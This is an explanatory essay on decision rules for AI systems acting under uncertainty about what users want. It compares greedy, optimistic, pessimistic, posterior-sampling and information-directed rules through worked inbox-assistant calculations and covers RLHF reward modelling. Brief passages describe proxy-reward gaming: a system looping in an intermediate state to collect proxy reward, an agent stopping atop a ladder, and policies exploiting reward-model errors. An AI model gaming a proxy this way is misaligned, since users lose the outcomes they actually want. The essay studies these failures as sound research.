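# Posterior Sampling, Optimism and Pessimism in Decisions Under Uncertainty About What People Want

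## The problem of acting while unsure what people want

Value uncertainty is uncertainty about how good outcomes are for the people a system serves. Recommender systems, household assistants and chatbots all act under it, because nobody can give them a complete account of what their users want. Each needs a decision rule to turn that uncertainty into a choice. An optimistic rule takes the option that could plausibly be best, a pessimistic rule takes the option with the best plausible worst case, and posterior sampling acts on one randomly drawn hypothesis about the person. Information-directed sampling weighs the expected loss against what the system would learn, and the greedy rule takes the option that looks best on current estimates. Which rule is safest seems to depend on whether anyone can undo a mistake, whether the system observes the reward from its choices, whether it can still gather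 data, and whether its stated uncertainty is accurate.

Suppose an assistant has managed a person's inbox for a year by moving newsletters into a folder and leaving everything else alone, and the person is content. It could instead archive the whole morning's mail and write a one-page summary. Some people would love this and others would hate it, and the assistant has no evidence about which kind of person it serves. On a scale from 0 to 1, suppose the familiar way is worth 0.6, while the summary is worth 0.9 to someone who loves it and 0.2 to someone who hates it. If the two cases are equally likely, the summary has an expected reward of 0.55, just below the familiar way, although its actual reward would be either well above or well below that average.

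### The formal setting

*Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) gives a compact mathematical version of this problem. The system has a set of actions. An unknown parameter φ describes how the world responds to them, and an unknown parameter θ describes what the person prefers. After taking an action a, the system observes an outcome o and earns a reward R(a, o, θ), which depends on both the outcome and the preference. The system never observes that reward. It can ask the person a question, and the answer gives it information about θ. In the paper's worked example, asking reduces its reward by 1 unit.

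The system starts with a prior, a probability distribution over φ and θ, and updates it on all the evidence so far to get the posterior. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of each hypothesis is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true. Suppose the assistant tries one summary and the person replies "nice". If people who love summaries say this 80% of the time, and people who hate them say it 40% of the time out of politeness, the probability that this person loves them rises from one half to two thirds. This one reply is enough to raise the expected reward of the summary to 0.67, above that of the familiar way.

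An older formulation is the assistance game, in which a human and an assistant share one reward function whose parameters only the human knows. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier studies mostly used around ten or fewer possible parameter settings, while its own test environment has about 10^400. Nobody can check that many settings one by one, so systems at this scale generally use approximate posteriors, whose accuracy is a separate question.

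### Uncertainty about values and uncertainty about the world

Uncertainty about the world is uncertainty about what an action will cause. A simple case from Jeon and Van Roy shows how it interacts with uncertainty about what a person values. Each action produces outcome 1 with probability φ and outcome 0 otherwise. The person values outcome 1 at θ and outcome 0 at 1 − θ, so the expected reward is φθ + (1 − φ)(1 − θ). If φ is 0.9, the expected reward is 0.82 for a person with θ = 0.9 and 0.18 for a person with θ = 0.1. If the system's average belief about θ is 0.5, the expected reward is 0.5 for every value of φ, so even perfect knowledge of φ doesn't help the system choose between actions until it learns something about the person.

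Resolving the two uncertainties also requires different sources of information. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent whose customer asks for a "later" flight. The agent can look up the ticket number and the available flights, but not what the customer means by "later". The paper's method samples several interpretations of the request and compares the next action that each implies. The agent asks the customer if the interpretations lead to different actions, and consults its tools if the right action is still unclear within each interpretation. Across 19,022 steps in a customer-service benchmark, 89.1% of the missing information concerned the world and 10.9% concerned the user. The user's smaller share still matters, because misreading one preference is enough to book the wrong flight.

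Value uncertainty has more than one cause. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, discuss a home assistant that predicts a person's preferences about lighting and blinds. A 50% prediction may mean that the assistant has hardly observed this person and is relying on data about other people, or that the person really does choose differently from day to day. Asking a question helps in the first case. In the second, more questions only annoy the person, and a reversible action may be better.

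Value uncertainty is hard to reduce because a system that serves people usually sees only signs of how well it did, whereas a system that predicts the weather eventually sees the weather. Ratings are one sign, but biased or inconsistent raters can make them differ from the true reward. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) reports evidence that people are fairly accurate when they choose among a few options, which is a reason to ask for comparisons instead. Behaviour is another sign, but it is ambiguous when people are still finding out what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models an assistant that sees what a person chooses but not how much the person enjoyed it. A person who does better alone does not necessarily do better with the assistant's help, because the assistant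 needs choices that reveal what the person has experienced.

This last case does not fit an assumption behind much of the theory. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) suppose that designers could write down their preferences completely, given enough time, so that uncertainty about reward comes only from not having done so. No amount of questioning at the start would be enough for people who discover their tastes by experience.

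A designer can also supply a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for what people want. The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) show how a small error in a proxy can do great damage. In one example, a system must pass through an unpleasant intermediate state, worth −1, to reach a goal worth a large amount M. The designer gives the intermediate state a proxy reward of M/20 because it leads to the goal. After each visit to the goal, the system must wait a very long time before the next, so it earns the most proxy reward by staying in the intermediate state forever, where the true reward is −1 at every step. Learning from human choices does not remove the problem, since people often choose things for what they lead to. In an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a system trained on people's choices climbed a ladder towards a key and stopped at the top.

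### Regret and confidence bounds

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among actions whose average rewards the chooser can learn only by trying them. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". In the basic version, as Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, presents it, the chooser does see the reward of each action it takes. The standard measure of performance is regret, the reward lost by not having taken the best action every time. If μ(a) is the average reward of action a, then over T rounds

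regret = T × (highest μ) − (sum of μ(a) over the actions taken).

In the inbox case, suppose the person would love the summaries but the assistant keeps to the familiar way for thirty mornings. The regret is 30 × 0.3 = 9. If the person hates the summaries and the assistant gives up after three attempts, the regret is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Small losses from missed opportunities can add up to more than the losses from a few bad mornings.

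Simple regret is the loss on one final choice. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast it with total regret using two examples. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every patient who receives the worse treatment suffers, so total regret matters. A cosmetics company that tests several creams before selling one cares mainly about the cream it sells. The two aims conflict because a method that keeps total regret very low rarely tries the inferior options and so gathers little evidence about them. Bubeck and colleagues proved that the simple regret of such a method shrinks at best polynomially with the number of tests, whereas testing all options equally makes it shrink exponentially. With a small or moderate number of tests, the low-regret methods can still give the better final choice.

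Confidence bounds show how far an estimate could plausibly be from the truth. For rewards between 0 and 1, Slivkins uses the radius √(2 ln T / N), where T is the number of rounds and N is the number of times the system has tried the action. The true average lies within that distance of the observed average with probability at least 1 − 2/T⁴. The upper and lower confidence bounds are the observed average plus and minus the radius. With 1,000 rounds and 200 trials, the radius is 0.26, and halving it takes 800 trials in total. If a system makes one choice for one person each morning for thirty mornings, an action tried fifteen times has a radius of 0.67, which rules out almost nothing. A system that serves individuals therefore relies heavily on its prior or on data from other people.

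These bounds also cover only the error from a limited sample. If a person politely rates every summary 0.2 too high, more ratings will narrow the interval around the wrong number.

### From comparisons to a trained language model

The Bradley-Terry model turns reward differences into choice probabilities. It gives each option a hidden score r and assumes that

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

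Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. To learn the scores, a statistician finds the values that make the recorded choices most probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that such data identify only differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. Comparisons can therefore show that A is better than B without showing whether both are good or both are harmful, unless "do nothing" is one of the options.

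The model also depends on an assumption about how reliably people report their preferences. Liu and colleagues describe versions that multiply the score difference by a reliability parameter β for each person. A 65% preference for A then fits either a difference of 0.6 and a careful judge with β = 1, or a difference of 3 and a careless judge with β = 0.2. The model further assumes that one set of scores can describe everybody. Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* gives the example of three equal groups of pizza eaters. Overall, two thirds prefer pepperoni to mushroom, two thirds mushroom to Hawaiian, and two thirds Hawaiian to pepperoni. No single score per pizza can reproduce that cycle.

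Developers use this model to train language models. They start with a language model that has learned to predict text and then to imitate good answers written by people. Human annotators compare pairs of its answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any answer. Policy optimisation then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. (A "policy" is a rule for choosing actions, here the probabilities that the language model gives to its answers.) Some later methods skip the reward model and fit the language model to the comparisons directly.

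An unrestrained search for high scores would find answers that exploit mistakes in the reward model, and could lead to overoptimization, where the true reward falls while the proxy still rises. Developers therefore usually subtract a KL penalty and maximise

expected score − τ × KL(new model, reference model).

The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. The number τ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(score/τ). Suppose the reference model gives an answer 1% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 2 points above all the others. The answer's share rises to about 7% with τ = 1 and to more than 99% with τ = 0.2. The objective includes a single score for each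 answer and no measure of how uncertain that score is.

### What makes a choice safe or unsafe

Regret is a poor measure of danger, because it counts a missed benefit and an injury in the same units. Marklund and colleagues propose comparing a system's performance with two other reference points. Baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the system at all, and anything below it is harmful. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline, however, and that is hardly a catastrophe. To measure degree they add orthogonal value, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. In the building game *Minecraft* this could be a world of randomly placed blocks where people had built a city. Performance is catastrophic to degree η if it is no better than

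η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value).

In their small grid example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance of 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree one half. Performance is an average over everything the designer was unsure about, so a design that ruins one user in a hundred could still score above the baseline. The size of individual mistakes therefore needs separate attention.

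Whether anyone can undo a mistake matters as much as its size. The user of a chatbot can notice a wrong answer and discard it, as *Designing for Doubt* (2026) observes, but the effects of deleting a record, sending a message or making a payment persist. Later steps may also build on the mistake before anyone notices it. *Metis AI* (2026) cites a 1974 argument by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher that keeping the ability to choose differently later has a positive value when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain. Suppose that deleting old mail is worth 1 to the person, but there is a 10% chance that the mail matters and that deleting it causes a loss of 5. Deleting now has an expected value of 0.5. Waiting until the person knows, and deleting only if the mail is worthless, has an expected value of 0.9, but this advantage depends on the person finding out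 whether the mail matters.

Reversibility alone does not determine whether an agent should act when it is unsure what people want. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes by how one could recover from them, and treats this as a complement to judgements of severity and authorisation. An unwanted thank-you note cannot be unsent, but the harm is trivial. Losing access to a hospital's patient records for a few minutes could be grave even if the access can be restored.

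The remaining consideration is who bears the consequences of a mistake. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which grades the harm that agents do, distinguishes effects that stay within the user's own files from those that reach another party. If the inbox assistant archives a message, the result falls on its user, but a blunt reply to a colleague also affects the colleague. The assistant can infer little about the colleague's wishes from its beliefs about its user. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study a system that acts for several people and tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Those people may have a reason to misstate what they want. An and colleagues add a more ordinary danger, that a shared assistant comes to treat the wishes of the person it observes most often as those of the whole household.

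### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about decision rules comes from proofs, simulations, experiments on language models and records of systems used on people. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. Jeon and Van Roy's results, for example, hold for any number of actions, but they assume a person whose preferences are fixed and whose preference about one action reveals nothing about the others. Proof that a rule fails in so simple a setting is a serious warning about the rule, but success there may not carry over to real users.

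In a simulation, the researcher invents the person and so can calculate the regret exactly. Simulations can also cover cases where theory gives little guidance, such as the moderate numbers of trials that Bubeck and colleagues examined. How well the results apply to real people depends on how closely the invented people resemble them.

Experiments on language models involve real text and the actual errors of trained reward models, but their "true" reward is usually still a substitute, such as another model's score or a panel's verdict. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the user is a language model with a written goal, so it always has a definite preference to report.

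Records of adaptive systems used on patients, customers or students show what happened to real people, including harms that designers didn't think to model. Operators generally record something measurable, such as clicks or test results, instead of what people wanted. Unless operators assigned decision rules at random, the records rarely show how the same people would have fared under another rule.

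## Five decision rules and what each does in a worked example

All five rules start from the same posterior but calculate different things from it. For example, suppose the inbox assistant chooses each morning between the familiar way of handling mail (A) and the summary (B). After a year of evidence, its belief about the value of A to this person is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Its belief about B has a mean of 0.5 and a larger standard deviation of 0.3, because it knows much less about B. The person never comments on the mail, so the assistant learns nothing about the value of either option by acting.

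The assistant can also use a morning's turn to ask a question. This scores −0.05, because the mail stays unsorted and the question is a small nuisance, but the answer reveals for certain which option is better for this person. If the two beliefs are independent, the difference B − A has a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.3²) = 0.304, so the summary (B) has a 0.37 probability of being the better option.

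### The best guess and the two bounds

The greedy rule estimates a model from the evidence so far, then takes the action a with the highest expected reward, E[R(a) | evidence]. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes it as perhaps the simplest and most common approach to repeated decisions. In the example, the expected rewards are 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B and −0.05 for asking, so a greedy assistant takes A every morning. The standard deviations don't affect the choice.

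This can go wrong even when the system observes its rewards. Russo and colleagues describe a system choosing among three actions that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, with an initial estimate of 50% for each. Suppose it tries the worst action first and succeeds twice. Its estimate for that action rises well above 50%, while its estimates for the other two stay the same. As it repeats the action, the estimate settles near 70%. That is still higher than its estimates for the better actions, so it may never try them.

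Optimism addresses this problem by giving uncertain actions the benefit of the doubt. Jeon and Van Roy credit upper confidence bounds to a 1985 paper by the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins. The system takes the action with the highest upper bound, observes the result and updates its bounds. With normal beliefs, a simple upper bound is

mean + c × (standard deviation),

where the designer chooses c. With c = 2 the bounds are 0.70 for A and 1.10 for B, so an optimistic assistant sends the summary.

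Under optimism, the assistant sends the summary every morning for as long as it runs, although there is a 63% chance that the person would be better off without it. It never receives evidence of how the summary turned out, so the bounds stay at 0.70 and 1.10. The argument for optimism, that a wrong guess soon corrects itself, depends on such evidence. If the assistant learned that the summary had turned out badly, it would lower the summary's upper bound and go back to the familiar way.

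A pessimistic assistant takes the action with the highest lower bound, mean − c × (standard deviation). With c = 2, the lower bounds are 0.50 for A and −0.10 for B, so it chooses A, the familiar way. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) trace this rule through papers from 2015 onwards on learning from a fixed record of past decisions. A system learning this way cannot try an action to see whether its estimate was too high.

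Another form of pessimism works directly with hypotheses about the person. The designer lists the plausible hypotheses, and the system takes the action with the best worst case among them:

choose a to maximise the minimum, over plausible θ, of E[R(a) | θ].

Developers who train language models sometimes put several reward models in place of the hypotheses and use the lowest of their scores.

Xiao and colleagues express optimism, greed and pessimism in one formula. Each action's index is its observed average plus α/√n, where n is the number of times the action has been observed, and the system takes the action with the highest index. A positive α gives optimism, zero gives the greedy rule and a negative α gives pessimism. In the inbox example, the equivalent indices are 0.6 + 0.05c for the familiar way and 0.5 + 0.3c for the summary. They are equal at c = 0.4, so the assistant chooses the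 summary when c is higher and the familiar way when c is lower. The greedy and pessimistic assistants behave identically here because the familiar way has both the higher mean and the narrower spread. If the summary's mean were 0.7, the greedy assistant would choose it, but the pessimistic assistant would still refuse it because its lower bound would be 0.1.

The designer chooses how wide to make the bounds, and this choice has large effects. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, point out that an optimistic rule's performance depends critically on how its designer constructs the confidence sets. Russo and colleagues' tutorial simulates a recommender that shows 10 of 50 items in each period. Its total regret was 711 with the standard bonus for uncertainty, 160 with a tenth of that bonus, and 334 with no bonus, which is the greedy rule. Posterior sampling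 had a regret of 183 and has no bonus to tune.

### Posterior sampling

William Thompson proposed the earliest form of posterior sampling in 1933, for trials comparing two medical treatments. As *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) recounts, he suggested giving each treatment to a share of future patients equal to the current probability that it is the better one. Researchers largely ignored the idea for most of the next eight decades, though several rediscovered it independently.

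In the modern version, the system draws one hypothesis from the posterior, takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true, observes what happens and updates the posterior. It chooses each action with the same probability as in Thompson's proposal, because the chance that a random draw favours an action equals the posterior probability that the action is best. The method is therefore also called "probability matching", including in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014).

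Russo and colleagues use three actions to show how posterior sampling directs trials toward actions that might be best. A system has tried the first action 1,000 times with 600 successes, the second 1,000 times with 400 successes, and the third only five times with two successes. The second and third have the same observed success rate, but the second is almost certainly not the best action, whereas the third might be. Posterior sampling chooses the three actions with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. A rule that experimented at random would waste trials on the second action by choosing it as often as the third.

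Two details of the procedure are easy to get wrong. First, the system should draw a plausible average reward for each action; Russo and colleagues warn against drawing a plausible single outcome. Second, it should finish the plan it chose under one hypothesis before drawing another. Russo and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor that has a reward at one end, equally likely to be the left or the right. If the ends are ten steps away and each attempt lasts ten steps, a system that draws a new hypothesis at every step wanders at random and reaches an end in 1 of every 512 attempts. A system that draws once per attempt walks straight to one end and learns on the first attempt where the reward is. Similarly, an assistant that changed its hypothesis about the person halfway through summarizing the morning's mail would leave the summary half finished.

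In the worked example, posterior sampling sends the summary on 37% of mornings and keeps to the familiar way (A) on the rest. Because the person stays silent, the 37% never changes, and the average reward is 0.563 per morning, less than the 0.6 from always taking A. People in psychology experiments often behave similarly. If a light comes up red 60% of the time and green 40% of the time, many people guess red on about 60% of trials and are right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while always guessing red would make them right 60% of the time. Random variation in choices can be worth the lost reward, but only when it produces evidence that improves later choices.

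### The value of an answer

None of the four rules described so far leads the assistant to ask. A greedy system compares an expected reward of −0.05 for asking with 0.6. The upper bound for asking is also −0.05, because the assistant is certain about that score. Under posterior sampling, the assistant would ask only if it drew a hypothesis in which both ways of handling the mail were worth less than −0.05, and for A that would mean a value 13 standard deviations below the mean. The pessimistic rule ranks asking above the summary, since −0.05 is higher than −0.10, but this comparison gives no value to the answer itself. Jeon and Van Roy describe such rules as "information-blind", because they select an action only when it could plausibly be the best one in itself.

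The answer is in fact valuable. Without it, the best that the assistant can do is to take A and earn 0.6 per morning. With it, the assistant takes whichever option is better, which improves on A whenever B − A is positive. If the difference has mean m and standard deviation s, the average improvement is

s × φ(m/s) + m × Φ(m/s),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to its left. With m = −0.1 and s = 0.304, this gives 0.304 × 0.378 − 0.1 × 0.371 = 0.078. Asking costs 0.65 compared with taking A that morning, made up of the 0.6 that the assistant gives up and the 0.05 for the nuisance. Eight later mornings recover 0.62 of this and nine recover 0.70, so the question pays for itself on the ninth.

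Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, use an extreme case to show how much a system can lose by overlooking such actions. There are K ordinary actions, one of which pays 1 while the others pay nothing. Another action pays 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the winning action, so using it once identifies the winner. But it never pays more than one half, so neither an optimistic rule nor posterior sampling ever selects it. Both rules try the ordinary actions one by one, and their expected regret grows in proportion to K.

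### Information-directed sampling

Russo and Van Roy proposed information-directed sampling to deal with this problem. At each turn the system chooses a probability for every action so as to minimise

(expected regret)² / (information gain).

The expected regret here covers only that turn. Information gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty about which action is best, measured by the entropy −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability that a given action is best and the sum covers all the actions. Entropy is zero when the system is certain, and its unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural.

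The system calculates the expected regret and information gain of each action, then finds the mixture of actions with the lowest ratio and draws an action from it. Russo and Van Roy proved that some mixture of at most two actions always achieves the minimum, so the system can check the pairs one at a time.

In the example, the better of the two options is worth 0.678 on average. The expected regret is therefore 0.078 for A, 0.178 for B and 0.728 for asking. The first two yield no information. Asking removes all the uncertainty about which is better, which is −0.37 ln 0.37 − 0.63 ln 0.63, or about 0.66 nats. B drops out, because it loses more than A and teaches no more. If the assistant asks with probability q and otherwise takes A, the ratio is

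(0.078 + 0.65q)² / (0.66q).

This equals 0.37 at q = 0.05 and 0.80 at q = 1. Its lowest value is 0.31, at q = 0.078/0.65 = 0.12. The assistant therefore asks with probability 12% each morning and otherwise keeps to the familiar way. Once it has the answer, it always takes the better option.

| Rule | What the assistant does | Expected regret over thirty mornings |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | takes A | 2.3 |
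| Optimism | takes B | 5.3 |
| Posterior sampling | takes B 37% of the time, otherwise A | 3.4 |
| Pessimism | takes A | 2.3 |
| Information-directed sampling | asks 12% of the time until it has the answer, otherwise takes A | 1.3 |
| For comparison: asking on the first morning | then takes the better option | 0.7 |

The last two rows differ because information-directed sampling does not depend on how many decisions remain. The probability of asking is 12% whether the assistant has a thousand mornings left or only one. On the final morning an answer is useless, and the 12% chance of asking wastes 0.078 on average. With many mornings left, the assistant should ask at once, but on average it waits until the eighth or ninth. Russo and Van Roy chose a rule that depends only on current beliefs because, over a long period, the ideal choice changes little from one turn to the next. That reasoning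 suits a service that will be used for years better than a single conversation.

A less obvious weakness of the formula is that the 0.66 in the denominator has no effect on q in this example. Asking is the only informative action, so its information gain only rescales the whole ratio. If the person answered almost at random, the assistant would expect to learn almost nothing but would still ask on 12% of mornings. The amount of information matters only when the system can choose between several informative actions.

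The knowledge gradient, an older rule that Russo and Van Roy discuss, does include the number of turns left. An action's score is its expected reward plus the number of later turns multiplied by the expected improvement in the best available choice. With n mornings still to come, the score is −0.05 + 0.078n for asking and 0.6 for the familiar way. The assistant would ask whenever at least nine more mornings remain, which is the right answer here.

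But this rule fails when the system has to combine several weak pieces of evidence. In another of Russo and Van Roy's examples, one action is known to succeed half the time, while a second succeeds either three quarters or one quarter of the time. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the second action has the higher success rate. A single success raises this chance to 43%, but the action's expected reward is then 0.46, still below the first action's 0.5. No single trial could change the system's choice, so the knowledge gradient assigns no value to any trial and the system never tries the second action. Information-directed sampling always gives the second action some probability of being chosen, because each trial reduces the uncertainty a little.

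Optimism and posterior sampling also ignore how much time is available. Russo and colleagues imagine a gambler who plays a machine with many levers while waiting for friends. If there is time for fewer plays than there are levers, the gambler should settle for the best lever found so far. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Tse and Van Roy, 2017) proposes a version of posterior sampling for such cases that gives more weight to early rewards than to late ones.

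It also matters which information a rule rewards. Suppose a shop can display every product at once and the customer buys their favourite. Displaying everything is the best policy whatever the customer likes, so the shop doesn't need to learn the customer's preferences. Russo and Van Roy show that a rule rewarding any information about preferences can still lead the shop to withhold the favourite to discover the second choice, then withhold both to discover the third. Rewarding only information about which action is best avoids this. Jeon and Van Roy's version of the rule rewards information about all the unknown parameters, which is reasonable in their setting but could encourage an assistant to ask a person about preferences that would never affect its actions.

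### A rare and severe loss

In the first example the two options differ by only a few tenths. Suppose now that the assistant knows the familiar way is worth 0.6. The summary has a 95% chance of being worth 0.9 to this person and a 5% chance of being worth −10, because the person's work might depend on seeing every message in full. The summary's expected value is 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.355, which is less than 0.6, so a greedy assistant keeps to the familiar way.

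Posterior sampling sends the summary 95% of the time, because on 95% of draws the hypothesis is that the summary is worth 0.9, which makes it the best action. The average reward is 0.95 × 0.355 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.37, compared with 0.6 from always taking A. The rule would still send the summary 95% of the time if the bad case were a harmless 0.5, or if it were −1,000 and the summary's expected value fell to about −49. It ignores the size of losses because the probability of choosing an action depends only on how likely that action is to be the best. In Thompson's proposal for medical trials, the proportion P likewise reflects the chance that a treatment is better, so it would be the same whether the worse treatment caused a headache or a death.

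An optimistic assistant sends the summary too. Some versions of the rule use a high percentile of the posterior as the upper bound, which gives 0.9 for the summary. Others use the mean plus two standard deviations. The standard deviation here is 2.38, so that bound is 5.11, far more than the summary could be worth. Making the bad case worse raises the bound further, because it widens the distribution. With a bad case of −1,000, the bound is 387. This formula suits roughly symmetrical beliefs, but it can be badly misleading when all the danger lies on one side.

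Information-directed sampling does respond to the stakes, because it uses expected regret. If the assistant can ask the same question as before, the answer is now worth 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285 per later morning. The probability of asking rises to 0.285/0.65 = 44%, and the assistant never sends a summary before it has the answer.

Much of this verdict depends on the person's silence. If the assistant could instead see a summary's true value right after sending it, and return to the familiar way the next day, the first summary would carry a 5% chance of losing 10.6 once and a 95% chance of gaining 0.3 on that morning and every later one. The expected change is a loss of 0.245 over one morning, but a gain of 0.04 over two and about 8 over thirty. Trying the summary, as posterior sampling readily does, is then sensible on average. When the reward stays hidden, a person in the unlucky 5% would receive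 about 28 bad summaries in thirty mornings. Seeing the reward doesn't help if a single missed message has already done permanent damage.

Chang and Tan (2021), in *A Unifying Theory of Thompson Sampling for Continuous Risk-Averse Bandits*, analyse risk-averse versions of posterior sampling that replace the average reward with other measures. One is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. These rules apply the measure to the possible outcomes under the hypothesis the system has drawn. They therefore guard against bad luck under that hypothesis but not against drawing the wrong one, which is the danger to this person. In the inbox case, each hypothesis assigns the summary one definite value, so there is no spread of outcomes to penalise, and a risk-averse assistant of this type would still send the summary 95% of the time.

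### How pessimistic to be

How well pessimism protects against a rare, severe loss depends on where the designer sets the bound. If the assistant judges each option by the 10th percentile of its value, it sends the summary, because only 5% of the probability lies at −10 and the 10th percentile is 0.9. At the 1st percentile, the summary counts as −10 and the assistant keeps to the familiar way. The choice changes at 5%, the probability of the bad case, so a designer who does not know that probability cannot tell which choice a given percentile will produce. A percentile also does not reflect how bad the outcomes below it are, so at the 10th percentile the assistant would send the summary even if the bad case were −1,000.

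Taking the minimum over hypotheses makes the decision depend on which hypotheses the designer includes. If the designer discards every hypothesis with a probability below 10%, that removes the dangerous one, and the assistant sends the summary. If the designer keeps every hypothesis, the assistant won't send the summary even when the chance of harm is one in a million. Sending it would then have an expected value of almost exactly 0.9, and the person would lose nearly 0.3 every morning by not receiving it.

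Applying CVaR to the posterior itself avoids both extremes. In the original case, the worst tenth of the probability is half −10 and half 0.9, which averages −4.55, so the assistant keeps to the familiar way. With a one-in-a-million risk, the average over the worst tenth is almost 0.9, so the assistant sends the summary. The designer still has to choose what share of the probability to average over, but both the probability and the size of the loss now affect the result.

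All of these calculations assume that the posterior is accurate. Suppose the true chance of the bad case is 5%, but the assistant's posterior puts it at 0.5%. The expected value of the summary then appears to be 0.85 and its 1st percentile is 0.9, so an assistant using either measure sends it. The average over the worst tenth is 0.355, so an assistant using that measure still chooses the familiar way, but this average would also exceed 0.6 if the posterior put the chance at 0.2%.

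## Proofs about repeatable choices with visible rewards

Optimism and posterior sampling both did worse than the greedy rule in the inbox example because the person never commented, so the assistant learned nothing from its experiments. The best-known mathematical results on these two rules concern a more favourable situation, in which the system sees the reward of each action it takes and can choose from the same actions again in the next round.

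### Why optimism works

If the assistant can see how each morning went for the person, an optimistic choice either works well immediately or gives a disappointing result that lowers the upper bound.

Russo and Van Roy express this argument as an inequality. Let μ(a) be the true average reward of action a and U(a) its upper bound. If the system takes action a and the best action is a*, then

μ(a*) − μ(a) ≤ [μ(a*) − U(a*)] + [U(a) − μ(a)].

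The inequality holds because the system takes the action with the highest upper bound, so U(a) is at least U(a*). When the best action's upper bound is valid, the first bracket is zero or negative, so the loss in a round is no larger than the second bracket, which is the amount by which the system overestimated the action it took. The system then observes a reward that helps to correct this overestimate.

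The same reasoning limits how often the system can repeat a mistake. Suppose an action's true average reward is Δ below that of the best action. The system takes this action only while the action's upper bound is at least as high as the best action's true average, and a valid upper bound is at most two radii above the action's true average. With the radius √(2 ln T / N) from Slivkins, where N is the number of earlier trials of the action, N cannot exceed 8 ln T / Δ². Over 1,000 rounds, the system could take an action that is 0.4 worse than the best up to about 345 times. With K actions, total regret grows no faster than about √(KT ln T), so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

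### From optimism to posterior sampling

Posterior sampling uses no upper bounds, but Russo and Van Roy proved that a similar argument applies to it. Because it takes each action with the posterior probability that the action is best, the sampled action a and the truly best action a* have the same distribution, given the history so far. Any upper bound that depends only on the history must have the same expected value for both:

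E[U(a) | history] = E[U(a*) | history].

Adding U(a) and subtracting U(a*) then leaves the expected loss unchanged, which gives

E[μ(a*) − μ(a)] = E[U(a) − μ(a)] + E[μ(a*) − U(a*)].

In the inbox example, the upper bounds are 0.70 and 1.10, and posterior sampling sends the summary 37% of the time. The expected upper bound is therefore 0.63 × 0.70 + 0.37 × 1.10 = 0.848 for both the sampled action and the best one. The sampled action is worth 0.563 on average and the best one 0.678, so the two terms on the right are 0.848 − 0.563 = 0.285 and 0.678 − 0.848 = −0.170. They add up to the expected loss of 0.115 per morning. The equation holds even if the person stays silent, but the 0.285 shrinks only when rewards are visible, so without them the total loss grows every morning.

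The upper bounds appear only in the proof. An optimistic rule's guarantee depends on the bounds its designer built, whereas the result for posterior sampling holds for every possible set of bounds, including the best. Russo and Van Roy think this is probably why posterior sampling beat several optimistic rules in their simulations.

For K actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the regret of posterior sampling, averaged over the prior, is provably at most 2K + 4√(KT(2 + 6 ln T)) once the number of rounds, T, exceeds K. With two actions, this bound is higher than the largest possible regret until about 1,500 rounds. After a million rounds, it guarantees an average regret of at most about 0.05 per round. Actual regret can be far smaller, but the bound is only informative over many rounds, as on a busy website, and gives no useful guarantee for thirty mornings with one person.

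### What Bayesian regret leaves out

These results concern Bayesian regret, which averages over the prior as well as over chance events. For the inbox assistant, this is an average over all the people it might be serving, weighted by each type's prior probability. An average regret of 1 over thirty mornings could mean that everyone loses 1, or that one person in thirty loses the maximum of 30 and the others lose nothing. The average limits how common large losses can be, since at most one person in ten can lose ten times the average.

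In *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, Osband and Van Roy (2017) describe Bayesian bounds as generally weaker than worst-case bounds. A worst-case bound holds for every environment in some class, so it also holds for any average over that class, but a bound on an average need not hold for every environment.

The average also depends on the prior being right. Russo and Van Roy show that if it is wrong, the regret over the actual population is at most the regret calculated from the assumed prior times a correction factor. This factor is the largest ratio of a type's true probability to its assumed probability. If 5% of people would suffer badly from summaries and the probability in the assistant's prior is 0.5%, the factor is 10. If the probability in the prior is zero, the result puts no limit on the regret.

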